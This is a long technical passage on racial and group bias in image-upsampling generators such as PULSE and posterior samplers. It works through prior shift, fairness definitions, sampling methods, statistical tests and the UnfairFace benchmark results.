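Mode collapse, in which a GAN never learns to produce some kinds of image in its training data, could have the same effect. According to Zentralwerkstatt, the researchers Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White suggested it as the cause of PULSE's white faces, and Menon and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. The counts give this little support. StyleGAN2-ADA kept its training mix, and Black faces make up 10.1% of StyleGAN's outputs, which is if anything more than their 4% share of FFHQ, though different people labelled the two sets. However, a generator can keep a group's share while losing much of the variety within it, and a search will then find fewer faces from that group that fit a particular input.

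Training can also add a skew that the frequencies in the data don't explain. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used StyleGAN3's discriminator, the half that learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, to score the photographs in FFHQ for realism. Raters judged most of a sample from the 100 highest-scoring faces to be white and none to be Black, while Black faces were the largest group in a sample from the bottom 100. Scores also rose with brightness and redness, though very bright and very red pictures are rare in FFHQ. Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator, because the generator learns by trying to fool it. That is plausible for how the faces look, but the counts by Maluleke and colleagues suggest that the racial mix can survive such training.

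### When the users differ from the training photographs

Even a perfect sampler will produce the wrong demographic mix if its prior describes a population with a different mix from the input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) defines prior shift as a change in how common the classes are while the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a disease causes the same symptoms during an outbreak as before, but a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease.

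If 500 people from A and 500 from B use a sampler that copies the posterior for the 80/20 population, they send in 625 A-like pictures and 375 B-like ones. The sampler outputs A for 6/7 of the A-like pictures and 2/3 of the B-like ones, so about 786 of the 1,000 outputs are A. A is half of the users but 79% of the outputs, close to its 80% share of the original population. About 381 people from B come out as A and only 95 from A come out as B, so the errors no longer balance.

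Changing the data and the method separately shows how much each contributes to the drift when the users are the same even split. The table gives A's share of the outputs.

| Method | Trained on 80% A | Trained on 50% A |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the posterior | 79% | 50% |
| Output the more probable group | 100% | 63% |

Balancing the training data eliminates the drift for the sampler, but A's share is still 13 points too high with the best guess, because A-like pictures are more common than B-like ones. Changing the method alone lowers A's share from 100% to only 79%. Real upsamplers show the same two effects. When Laszkiewicz and colleagues retrained their upsamplers on a balanced set of faces, every method became fairer, but PULSE stayed heavily skewed.

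Retraining isn't the only remedy for prior shift. Because appearance within each group is unchanged, the likelihood part of Bayes' rule is still correct, and one can replace the old prior odds with the new:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new group odds / old group odds)

In the example, the odds of group A to group B in the population change from 4:1 to 1:1, so the correction divides all posterior odds of A by four, from 6 to 1.5 for an A-like picture and from 2 to 0.5 for a B-like one. These odds correspond to the probabilities of 60% and 33% given earlier for an evenly split population. With 625 A-like pictures and 375 B-like ones, A then makes up 625 × 0.6 + 375 × 1/3 = 500 of the 1,000 outputs. An operator could apply this correction to an existing sampler by keeping every output in B, keeping each output in A with probability one quarter, and drawing again after each rejection.

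The arithmetic is simple, but the operator has to choose the groups and be able to label the outputs, so the correction isn't oblivious. Appearance within each group must also be unchanged, which fails if, say, the new users in B are older than the people in B in the training set, or use worse cameras. The original probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that they match how often each group is the true one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that neural networks are often overconfident. If a network gives odds of 20 to 1 for A where 6 to 1 is right, dividing by four still leaves A favoured by 5 to 1, rather than 1.5 to 1.

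The operator must also know the group shares in both the training data and the new inputs. Counting labels gives the training shares. The new shares are usually unknown, but the operator can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. A standard method, which Sipka and colleagues credit to Saerens and colleagues, starts from the training shares, calculates the group probabilities for every input, takes their average as the new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. In the example, A's estimated share falls from 80% to 79%, then 77%, and eventually settles at 50%.

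Blur makes such estimates noisy because A's share then only weakly affects the number of A-like pictures. With 1,000 users, chance alone can easily move the estimate by 12 percentage points in either direction. Some methods can also return impossible values. Sipka and colleagues describe a classifier that is right 80% of the time for each of two classes. If it puts every new image in the first class, the usual calculation gives that class a share of 133% and the other minus 33%. They propose a version that keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.

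Reweighting cannot bring back a group that the prior leaves out, because zero times any factor is still zero. *Tackling the Problem of Distributional Shifts* (2024) came close to this case by training a prior on handwritten digits without any 4s and using it to restore degraded images that included 4s. The restored 4s drifted towards 9, the most similar digit the prior had learned. After several rounds of retraining on its own restorations, the prior produced 4s and no longer produced 6s, which were absent from the new images, but the quality of its samples fell. Retraining also depends on informative inputs, because if an input contains no evidence, its posterior is just the prior, and training on the restorations changes nothing.

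### Whose population sets the target?

According to *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026), most diffusion-based samplers treat the learned prior as correct, although the true prior "is never known". For group shares, the true prior also depends on which population is meant, and a blurred picture doesn't determine that.

Suppose the training photographs are 80% A, the country is 90% A, and the users of one particular app are 30% A. For the same B-like picture, the probability of A is 67% if the training set is the reference, 82% if it is the country, and 18% if it is the app's users. With an equal split it is 33%. All four numbers follow from Bayes' rule, so "the mix implied by the input" is defined only relative to a chosen population.

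The training set is the easiest standard to use because it needs no further data and the guarantees for posterior sampling apply to it directly. Jalal and colleagues used it for their cats and dogs, picking test images in the same proportions as the training images. This is a sensible way to test a sampler, but the training set is a poor standard for a service. The 4% share of Black faces in FFHQ reflects whose pictures were on Flickr and which of them the collectors kept, not a decision about what the share should be.

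Outsiders can look up a country's demographic mix and check the outputs against it. But The Verge pointed out that a dataset matching the United Kingdom would be mostly white, and that a system trained on it would work better for white faces. A census also doesn't record who uses an app, and a product sold worldwide has no obvious country to compare it with. Maluleke and colleagues, for instance, compare FFHQ with the population of the world.

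LeCun argued for an equal split during the 2020 dispute, calling it the most efficient way to deal with biased data. Another researcher replied that this was an algorithmic choice too. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also measure fairness against equal shares, using 200 test faces for each of seven races. The best argument for an equal split is that, with two groups, it gives a posterior sampler equal hit rates whatever the users' actual mix. In the 80/20 population, the hit rate would fall from 81% to 53% for A and rise from 24% to 53% for B. However, B would make up 48% of the outputs despite being only 20% of the population. With more than two groups, equal shares don't guarantee equal hit rates.

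An equal split also depends on the list of groups. White people get one seventh under FairFace's seven categories, but one third under the three (Black, white and neither) that Maluleke and colleagues made by merging those seven. A designer who picks equal shares to avoid making a judgment about the population still has to decide which categories to use.

For a deployed service, its own users seem the best default population, because they are the ones whose faces come out wrong. Jalal and colleagues also define the originals as a distribution of users, so PR and SPE apply to those users. However, the mix of users is unknown and changes over time, and there is no natural point at which to stop dividing them into smaller populations. A photo app could use one prior for each country, each city, or each customer's album. Using the album would give the most accurate restorations, since most blurred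 faces in it probably belong to people who also appear there in sharp pictures, but the company would then have to infer the race of each customer's family and friends.

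## Does drawing at random from the possible originals solve the problem?

Once someone has chosen a reference population, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the possible originals for each input, and a generator can draw its output from that posterior. Jalal and colleagues prove that this is the only way to satisfy CPR for every possible grouping, including those nobody listed.

### Why no other rule works for every grouping

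Half of the proof follows directly from the definition of posterior sampling. The probability that a draw from p(x | y) falls in a given set of images is that set's posterior probability, which is all CPR requires.

Conversely, suppose a generator departs from the posterior for some input. Its probabilities and the posterior's both add up to one, so it must produce some images too often and others too rarely. If all the images it produces too often are treated as one group, that group's share of the outputs is larger than its posterior probability, and CPR fails. A generator that satisfies CPR for every possible group must therefore follow the posterior exactly.

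Suppose four faces fit an input, with posterior probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The first two are women, and the first and third wear glasses. A generator that returns them 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time would pass an audit by sex, because 70% of its outputs are women, as they should be, but only 50% wear glasses instead of 60%.

By the same reasoning, an imperfect sampler cannot get any group's frequency wrong by more than its total variation distance from the posterior, which is the total excess probability of the images it produces too often. In the example, this distance is 10 percentage points. If it were one point, the frequency of every group, however defined, would be accurate to within one point, but that error could still eliminate a group that makes up 1% of the posterior.

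All of this assumes that the sampler has the right prior. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) derives error bounds for posteriors based on a learned prior, and traces the error to the limited range of distributions the generator can represent and the finite number of training examples. The error from finite training data is presumably worst for groups with few photographs in the training set.

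Posterior sampling is also the only solution to a problem that doesn't mention groups. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) starts from two ordinary requirements for a restoration method. First, its outputs must be consistent with the inputs. If the inputs were made by plain shrinking, this means that shrinking each output must give back its input. Second, the outputs as a whole must have the same distribution as real photographs. The first requirement gives the outputs the right likelihood and the second gives them the right prior, so by Bayes' rule they have the right posterior. PULSE nearly meets the first requirement but fails the second because it returns white faces too often.

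### Random outputs and second attempts

A restorer that always gives the same output for the same input could try to imitate random sampling by letting tiny, accidental differences in a few pixels decide the result. Of 700 A-like pictures, it might turn 600 into A and 100 into B. The totals would be right, but two almost identical pictures of the same person could end up in different groups.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that this instability is unavoidable. They measure it with the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For any degradation that destroys information,

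K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where W is the distance between the distribution of output–input pairs and that of original–input pairs, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. As the restorer gets closer to the posterior, W shrinks towards zero and K grows without limit. They also show that an adversary can exploit the instability, using small changes to the input to alter the decisions of a system that relies on the restored image.

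A random sampler doesn't need to be unstable, but it can return a different face on each run. A user who knows what the original looked like can keep rerunning it until a face looks right, which supplies information that the blur removed. If the user's group has posterior probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent runs returns a face from that group is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a member of B with an A-like picture, q is 1/7, and the chance is 54% after five runs. If q is 2%, the chance is 18% after ten runs, and reaching 90% takes 114 runs.

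Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, found such rare outcomes in a real system. They masked the eyes in a portrait and had RePaint, a diffusion model for image completion, fill them in. Glasses appeared in none of 10 completions and in 2 of 100. They conclude that posterior sampling is a poor way to show people the range of possibilities, and propose choosing a few completions that differ as much as possible. In one user study, raters judged a version that pushed five outputs apart during generation to be more diverse than ordinary sampling in 70% of comparisons for super-resolution and 60% for inpainting. Raters judged the image quality to be at least comparable.

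Five faces chosen to differ from one another no longer appear in proportion to their probability, so they would fail a test of CPR. A service can meet both aims if it labels its outputs clearly. One method that Cohen and colleagues tried draws the first image at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen. A service could return the first image as its restoration and offer the rest as alternatives.

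### What posterior sampling optimises, and what it costs

The best guess maximises the average chance that a person comes out in the right group. Posterior sampling maximises a different average. Jalal and colleagues call the relevant quantity representation cross-entropy:

RCE = E[ −log P(x̂ ∈ c(x*) | y) ]

Here c(x*) is the group that the original belongs to, and E is the average over all originals and their inputs. Each person's penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that the generator puts them in their own group. The penalty is zero when the chance is 100% and rises to infinity as the chance falls to zero. Raising someone's chance from 1% to 2% lowers the total as much as raising someone else's from 50% to 100%.

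To see why CPR minimises this, fix one input. Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of group i, and qᵢ the probability that the generator's output is in group i. The expected penalty is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Its excess over the penalty for copying the posterior is −Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). Because log t is never more than t − 1,

Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0

so the excess can't be negative, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The argument works for each input and each partition, which means that posterior sampling minimises the score without knowing the groups.

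In the population of 800 and 200, copying the posterior gives an RCE of 0.478 (with natural logarithms), against 0.500 for the rule that ignores the picture. The geometric mean chance of seeing one's own group is 62% under the first rule and 61% under the second. Always answering A gives an infinite RCE because members of B have no chance of seeing their own group. The rule with equal hit rates of 60% also gives an infinite RCE, because it never returns A for the 200 members of A with B-like pictures. RCE therefore fits the idea that everyone should have some chance of seeing their own group. It is less persuasive as a reason to prefer CPR over RDP, because using the logarithm already assumes a way to weigh one person's chances against another's.

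Drawing at random is less accurate than making the best guess. In that population, the best guess puts 200 people in the wrong group and posterior sampling about 305. With two groups, sampling at most doubles the number of errors, because if the more likely group has probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p and a random draw with probability 2p(1 − p).

Pixel errors follow a similar rule. For a given input, the original and the output are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance. The average of the possible originals has the smallest possible expected squared error, which equals the variance. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) states this factor of two, and *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) converts it to 3 decibels on the scale engineers use for image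 quality. A sampler will therefore rank below a blurrier method in any benchmark that ranks restoration methods by pixel error.

Posterior sampling does much better when judged by how much data it needs to recover the original. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (2021) studies signals observed through a limited number of linear measurements, each a weighted sum of the signal's values. It proves that posterior sampling can recover most signals well from close to the minimum number of measurements any algorithm would need. When the input contains more than enough information to determine the original, the posterior is concentrated around that original, and drawing at random does little harm.

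### How to draw from a posterior that nobody can write down

A sampler can't list every possible face with its probability. Jalal and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, a procedure that starts from a random image and changes it slightly many times. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, give the update for a general distribution. Applied to the posterior, it is

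xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + (ε/2) ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | y) + √ε zₜ

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ε is a small step size, and zₜ is fresh random noise for each pixel. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the image that increases the quantity after it fastest. Bayes' rule splits this gradient in two:

∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(y | x) + ∇log p(x)

The divisor p(y), which would be very hard to calculate, drops out because it doesn't depend on x.

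The first gradient keeps the image faithful to the input. It equals Aᵀ(y − Ax)/σ², where A is the shrinking operation, x is the current image, y is the input, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in each input pixel. The procedure shrinks the current image, subtracts the result from the input, and spreads the difference back over the large image. If a block is too dark, all its pixels get lighter. The correction is stronger when the input has less noise, because σ² is smaller.

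The second gradient, known as the score, comes from a neural network and makes the image more like the training photographs. Song and Ermon train their network by adding noise to photographs and teaching it which way to change each pixel to recover the clean version. According to Laszkiewicz and colleagues, the sampler by Jalal and colleagues uses NCSNv2, a network of this type trained without access to the inputs to be restored. Changing from upsampling to another kind of restoration therefore requires only a different likelihood term.

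Without the random term zₜ, the procedure would become a search for the best guess, moving the image to a nearby peak in the posterior and leaving it there. In the simplest case, x is a single number whose posterior is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The gradient is (m − x)/v, which pulls x towards m, while the noise pushes it away. After many steps, x has mean m and variance v/(1 − ε/(4v)). With ε = v/10, that variance is 2.6% too large, and the error vanishes as the steps get smaller. In general, Song and Ermon note that the samples become exact as ε goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity, under some regularity conditions.

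This procedure has particular difficulty reproducing group frequencies. Suppose the posterior has two separate peaks, one for each group, and group B has weight π. Near B's peak, the log density is log π plus the log density within B. Because π is constant, the gradient of log π is zero, so the direction of each step there doesn't depend on B's weight. The sampled group frequencies are correct only if the image crosses between the peaks often enough, which can take a very large number of steps when almost no realistic images lie between them.

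Song and Ermon tested plain Langevin dynamics on two clouds of points with weights of one fifth and four fifths. It got the proportions visibly wrong, even with exact gradients. Their remedy, annealing, starts with gradients for a heavily noised version of the data, in which the clouds overlap and points can move freely between them. The noise level then falls in stages, and the points settle into the separate clouds. This recovered the correct proportions.

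Later methods keep the same two ingredients. The survey *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* (2025) describes diffusion models as powerful priors for posterior sampling, which they approximate by combining a denoising step with a term for fidelity to the input. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Super-Resolution under Gaussian Measurement Noise* (2025) uses a version in which the network predicts the clean image at each step, and the algorithm compares a shrunken copy of the prediction with the input and uses the difference to compute a correction.

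### Cats, dogs and faces

Jalal and colleagues tested their sampler on handwritten digits, faces, and cats and dogs. The cat and dog test gives the clearest comparison with PULSE. The training set and the 625 test images were each 20% cats and 80% dogs. They shrank the test images to 8 by 8 pixels. The last column below assumes that every wrong output showed the other animal.

| Method | Cats wrong, of 125 | Dogs wrong, of 500 | Cats among the outputs |
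|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 | 10 | 5% |
| Posterior sampling | 70 | 59 | 18% |

PULSE turned ten times as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats. When the training set was 80% cats, its errors fell mainly on dogs, so cats weren't simply harder to restore. The sampler's 129 errors split 70 to 59, close to the symmetry that SPE requires. If each error had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, and a split like PULSE's would practically never occur. The share of cats in the sampler's output also stayed near 20%, in line with PR.

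But the sampler still got most of the cats wrong (56%) and only 12% of the dogs, as CPR implies for groups of such unequal size. It also made more mistakes overall (129) than PULSE (111) or a program that always answers "dog" (125). Compared with PULSE, it raised the hit rate for cats from 19% to 44% but lowered the rate for dogs from 98% to 88%. Someone who cares about the minority will probably welcome that exchange.

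Jalal and colleagues restored 500 photographs of human faces from FFHQ and tabulated the group of each original against the group of its output. The groups depended on whether the person was a child and whether they wore glasses, but not on race, which FFHQ doesn't label. Jalal and colleagues regard their experiments as confirming the theory, and an exact posterior sampler would preserve the frequencies of every grouping, including race. But an approximate sampler, like the generator with four faces, can preserve the frequencies of one attribute and not another, so a good result for glasses doesn't establish that the program people actually run also preserves race.

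Laszkiewicz and colleagues later tested the same sampler on race. About a third of its outputs had the wrong race, whether its training faces were more than 80% white or evenly mixed. Of the five methods they compared, it was the least sensitive to the training data. But its images were blurry, and the hit rates still differed by more than chance would explain. The insensitivity is a little surprising, because an exact sampler follows its prior wherever the input is ambiguous. Either the 16 by 16 inputs contained a lot of information about race, or the sampler gave the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

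A sampler can also treat people unequally on measures other than group counts. Ohayon and colleagues construct a case in which the distribution of exact posterior sampling's outputs is much further from that of the originals for one group than for another.

### Changing the weights to equalise hit rates

A designer who prefers RDP can still use posterior sampling, but with a different prior. They multiply the prior probability of each image in group i by a weight wᵢ, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and sample from the resulting posterior. Jalal and colleagues show that for any partition there are weights that give all groups the same hit rate.

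The case of two groups, A and B, shows why. If B's weight is close to zero, almost every output is in A, so A's hit rate is near 100% and B's is near zero. As B's weight grows, its hit rate rises smoothly and A's falls, until almost all the outputs are in B. Somewhere in between, the two rates must be equal. This argument holds only if every group has at least a small chance of producing each input, which random noise in the pixels provides. If the inputs identified one group with certainty, no weight could lower that group's hit rate below 100%.

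For two groups, the right weights make the groups equally common in the prior. In the 80/20 example, sampling with these weights gives a hit rate of 53%, while the best rule with equal hit rates achieves 60% on the same inputs. The sampler does worse because it still answers at random where a fixed choice would be right more often.

Giving each group an equal share of the prior doesn't equalise hit rates when some groups are easier to recognise than others. Suppose there are three groups, C, D and E, and two kinds of picture. Nine tenths of the pictures from C are of the first kind, but only a tenth of those from D and E are, and nothing in a picture separates D from E. If the prior gives each group a third, posterior sampling has a hit rate of 74% for C and 44% for D and E. To equalise the rates, the designer has to cut C's weight to about a quarter of that of each other group, which gives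 all three a hit rate of 47%. Members of C lose 27 points so that the others can gain 3. That is a large loss to accept for equality when the real obstacle is that the pictures don't distinguish D from E.

To find the weights, a designer can measure hit rates on labelled test images, raise the weights of groups with low rates, and repeat. The designer needs a list of groups and a way to assign people to them. The weighted sampler still satisfies CPR for every grouping, but with respect to the reweighted population, where a small group may be as common as a large one. Its hit rates are equal only for the grouping the designer chose. If D and E were merged, their combined hit rate would be 94%, while C would stay at 47%.

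## How is a generator tested, and what have tests on faces found?

A tester has to count outputs by group, both to equalise hit rates by trial and error and to check any claim that a generator keeps the demographic mix. The count requires photographs of people whose groups are already known. A full test has seven steps.

1. Choose the groups and the reference mix before generating anything. Add a category for outputs that show no recognisable face, because they would otherwise vanish from the count.
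2. Collect originals with group labels, including enough from the smallest group to estimate its hit rate. With 50 faces, chance alone can move a hit rate of 50% by about 14 points in either direction.
3. Remove detail from the originals in the same way that real inputs lose it, with the same reduction in size and the same noise.
4. Generate one output for each input and keep the first one, as Jalal and colleagues did. Rerunning the generator until the face looks right would let the tester's knowledge of the original into the result.
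5. Label the outputs with the same categories, and the same classifier or raters, as the originals.
6. Tabulate the group of each original against the group of its output.
7. Calculate how far the table is from each definition, and test whether chance could explain the distance.

For PULSE on the cats and dogs, step 6 gives this table:

| | Output is a cat | Output is a dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
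| Original is a cat | 24 | 101 | 125 |
| Original is a dog | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 34 | 591 | 625 |

RDP compares the hit rates in the two rows, 24 out of 125 and 490 out of 500. PR compares the 34 cats among the outputs with the 125 among the originals. SPE compares the 101 errors in one direction with the 10 in the other.

The whole table is worth publishing because readers can use it to work out what the same generator would do for a different population. PULSE reconstructed 19% of cats and 2% of dogs as cats, so if half the originals were cats, about 11% of the outputs would be. This estimate holds as long as the cats and dogs in the new population look like those in the test.

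### Distances from a match

No real generator will satisfy RDP or PR exactly, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues turned each into a distance that is zero when the definition holds. For RDP, they divide each group's hit rate hⱼ by the sum of all the hit rates, which gives shares that add up to one:

sⱼ = hⱼ / Σₗ hₗ

With k groups, RDP holds when every share is 1/k. The chi-square distance adds up the squared deviations, and the Chebyshev distance is the largest single deviation:

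chi-square distance = k · Σⱼ (sⱼ − 1/k)²

Chebyshev distance = maxⱼ |sⱼ − 1/k|

For PR, let qⱼ be a group's share of the outputs and rⱼ its share in the reference mix. The distances are then

chi-square distance = Σⱼ (qⱼ − rⱼ)² / rⱼ

Chebyshev distance = maxⱼ |qⱼ − rⱼ|

Laszkiewicz and colleagues set every rⱼ to 1/k, since their test set has the same number of faces from each group. The cats and dogs need reference shares of 20% and 80%:

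| Distance | PULSE | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| RDP, chi-square | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| RDP, Chebyshev | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| PR, chi-square | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| PR, Chebyshev | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The Chebyshev distance for PR is the easiest to read. A value of 0.15 means that the share of cats among PULSE's outputs is 15 percentage points too low. The RDP distances are harder to interpret because dividing the hit rates by their sum discards their overall level. Hit rates of 90% and 45% give the same distance as hit rates of 2% and 1%, so a tester should also report the overall error rate.

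Pearson's chi-square test checks for PR by multiplying the chi-square distance by the number of outputs and comparing the result with a critical value. At the usual 5% level, that value is 3.84 for two groups and 12.6 for seven. PULSE scores 83 and the sampler 1.2. The test treats the outputs as independent draws from one fixed mix. The group totals vary less than such draws would, because the tester has fixed the number of originals in each group, so the test rejects PR too rarely.

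### Testing whether errors are symmetric

SPE has a simple test of its own. If b errors go in one direction and c in the other, McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is evidence against symmetry. For PULSE's 101 and 10 errors it is about 75, and for the sampler's 70 and 59 it is 0.9.

Jalal and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs of 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 pixels, and with training and test sets that were 80% cats. In all eight comparisons, PULSE's statistic is at least 17 and the sampler's is at most 3.3. The single-pixel case is a useful check because the right answer is known in advance. One pixel contains almost no information about the species, so a correct sampler should behave like the rule that ignores the picture. That rule would get about 100 of the 125 cats and 100 of the 500 dogs wrong, and the sampler got 102 cats and 106 dogs wrong.

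With more than two groups, Bowker's test adds up the same statistic over all pairs of groups. Jalal and colleagues judged symmetry by looking at their tables, but the test can be run on their printed counts. For the 500 faces from FFHQ, sorted into children and adults with and without glasses, the total is 2.6, below the critical value of about 11. For 500 handwritten digits in six groups, the total is 10.6, below the critical value of about 22.

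Neither result proves much, because a test may fail to reject symmetry only because there were too few errors. Only 10 of the 500 faces were children with glasses, and no other group exchanged more than four errors with them. An exact McNemar test needs at least six errors to reject symmetry, since five errors would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The pairwise tests for children with glasses therefore could not have rejected symmetry, whichever direction the errors went.

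Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 60% of errors really go in one direction, the test would detect the imbalance about 13% of the time with 20 errors, the number the sampler made between adults and children without glasses. With the 129 errors on cats and dogs, this rises to a little over 60%. Detecting the imbalance reliably, meaning 80% of the time, takes almost 200 errors. An interval is more informative here than a pass-or-fail result. Of the sampler's errors at 8 by 8 pixels, 54% fell on cats, with a 95% interval from 46% to 63%. This rules out an imbalance close to PULSE's 91% but does not rule out a moderate one.

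### Why nobody can observe CPR directly

CPR compares two frequencies for a single input. The first is how often the generator produces each group, which is easy to measure by running it a thousand times on that input. The second is each group's share of all the people who could have produced that input, which is hard to measure because a test set contains only one of them. A colour image of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, so two photographs practically never shrink to exactly the same input.

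Statisticians who check samplers in astronomy and medicine have the same difficulty. Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRA* that standard comparisons of two distributions need many samples from both, but here each input has only one sample from the true distribution. They and others therefore pool many inputs and check for a pattern that a correct sampler must produce.

For demographic groups, CPR implies calibration. To check this, a tester runs the generator many times on each test input and collects the inputs for which about 30% of the outputs fall in a group. If CPR holds, the posterior probability of the group is about 30% for each of those inputs, so about 30% of their originals should be in the group. The same must be true at every other percentage. If the generator is overconfident, then among inputs for which 95% of its outputs are in the majority group, perhaps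 only 80% of the originals are in that group.

If a generator is run only a few times per input, it can appear to fail this test even when it is perfect. Suppose a generator copies the posterior exactly for the earlier population of 800 and 200, and we run it ten times per input. About 161 inputs will have exactly three outputs in B. Of these, 83 are A-like pictures, for which the true frequency of B is 1/7, and 78 are B-like ones, for which it is 1/3. Only 24% of the 161 originals are in B, compared with 30% of the outputs, so the generator appears to be off by six points. One can correct for this by generating an eleventh output for each input and treating it as a pretend original. If CPR holds, the real and pretend originals have the same chance of being in B for every input, so about 24% of each should be in B among these 161 inputs.

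Sharief and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing their groups at random. They pick a random point in the space of images and one of the generator's outputs, and define the group as every image at least as close to the point as that output. The probability that the generator's outputs fall in such a group is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If n of N further outputs fall in the group and the generator is correct, the chance that the original does too is (n + 1)/(N + 2), or one third for three out of ten. Their score is the average probability that this formula gives to the true outcome, whether the original is in the group or outside it. The score approaches two thirds for a correct generator and can't fall below one half. The formula doesn't apply to a fixed group such as people over sixty, because its probabilities aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1.

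Passing a calibration check is necessary for CPR but not sufficient. In the 80/20 population, the rule that ignores the picture outputs B 20% of the time for every input, and 20% of all the originals are in B, so it passes perfectly. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, make the same point about checks that average over inputs. A generator can pass them by drawing from the prior, because errors in one part of the input space cancel errors in another. They instead measure the discrepancy separately under many rules, which can treat different kinds of input differently, and then average the results. A tester of faces can do something similar by sorting the inputs by a visible feature such as brightness. This reveals the mismatch, because the rule that ignores the picture still outputs B 20% of the time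 in each group, while 14% of the originals are in B among the A-like pictures and 33% among the B-like ones.

Representation cross-entropy also distinguishes posterior sampling from the rule that ignores the picture, and one can estimate it from repeated outputs. But its lowest achievable value depends on the unknown posterior, so one can use it to rank generators without being able to tell whether any of them satisfies CPR.

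Another way to test a generator without the originals is to invent a problem whose posterior has a known formula. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of diffusion-based methods this way in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that some missed the weaker of two peaks. For real images, they propose a measure that compares the generated samples with the gradient of the log posterior, so it needs no true samples. This measure is probably a poor test of group frequencies, because the gradient near a peak hardly depends on the peak's weight. Langevin dynamics struggles with group frequencies for the same reason.

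Nobody seems to have published a calibration test by demographic group for face upsamplers. The nearest evidence concerns whole images. *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?* (Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra, 2024) tested five Bayesian restoration methods, one of them a diffusion model. Each method produced a set of images with a stated probability of containing the original, and the test counted how often the set did contain it. The stated probabilities and actual frequencies broadly agreed in a few cases, but in general they didn't, and methods that restored images accurately could still give inaccurate probabilities. This is a reason to expect calibration failures for demographic groups too, though an error in the probability of a set of images need not change the share of any particular group.

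### The UnfairFace benchmark

The most thorough test on faces is the benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues. It starts from FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs spread roughly evenly over seven race labels. The researchers drew a subset of about 20,000, called UnfairFace, to imitate the racial mix of CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs. More than 80% of the faces in UnfairFace are labeled White, and 0.05%, or about ten, are labeled Southeast Asian.

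The researchers trained every method once on each training set, after finding that models already trained on FFHQ or CelebA gave poor results on FairFace's less tidy pictures. Each method then enlarged the same 1,400 test faces, 200 per race, from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. FairFace's classifier labelled the outputs. It is right only about 71% of the time, so the test set contains only originals that it labels correctly.

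Three of the five methods were introduced above: PULSE, the deterministic encoder pixel2style2pixel (pSp) and the posterior sampler of Jalal and colleagues. Denoising diffusion restoration models (DDRM) are also designed to sample from the posterior, but they run the diffusion in coordinates that separate the image information that shrinking preserves from the information it destroys. This makes them fast, at around 20 steps per image.

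The last method, fair-pSp, is a version of pSp by Tanjim and colleagues with three changes to its training:

- Stratified sampling changes how often training pictures from each group come up, so that the encoder sees rare groups more often.
- Contrastive learning pushes the encoder to place faces with the same label close together in the latent space and faces with different labels far apart.
- An extra penalty applies when a classifier assigns the output to the wrong group.

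Unlike posterior sampling, fair-pSp needs group labels during training. Tanjim and colleagues designed it for attributes with two values, such as wearing glasses or not, and released no code. Laszkiewicz and colleagues wrote their own version for seven races. They left out a small network that processed the latent points after standardisation, because including it made the results worse. Their figures may therefore understate the original's performance. But a method trained against a race classifier has an advantage when its results are scored with a race classifier.

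In the table, the figure before each arrow is for training on UnfairFace, and the figure after it is for training on FairFace. The distances are chi-square distances from equal hit rates and equal shares.

| Method | Wrong race | RDP distance | PR distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% → 59% | 0.34 → 0.12 | 0.86 → 0.21 |
| pSp | 56% → 37% | 0.24 → 0.04 | 0.71 → 0.13 |
| fair-pSp | 46% → 30% | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.07 |
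| Posterior sampling | 33% → 31% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.07 |
| DDRM | 68% → 36% | 0.70 → 0.05 | 1.49 → 0.04 |

Training on balanced data improved every distance. DDRM changed most, going from the worst PR distance of the five methods when trained on UnfairFace to the best when trained on FairFace. Balancing the data helped pSp far more than the three changes in fair-pSp did on skewed data, but doing both worked best.

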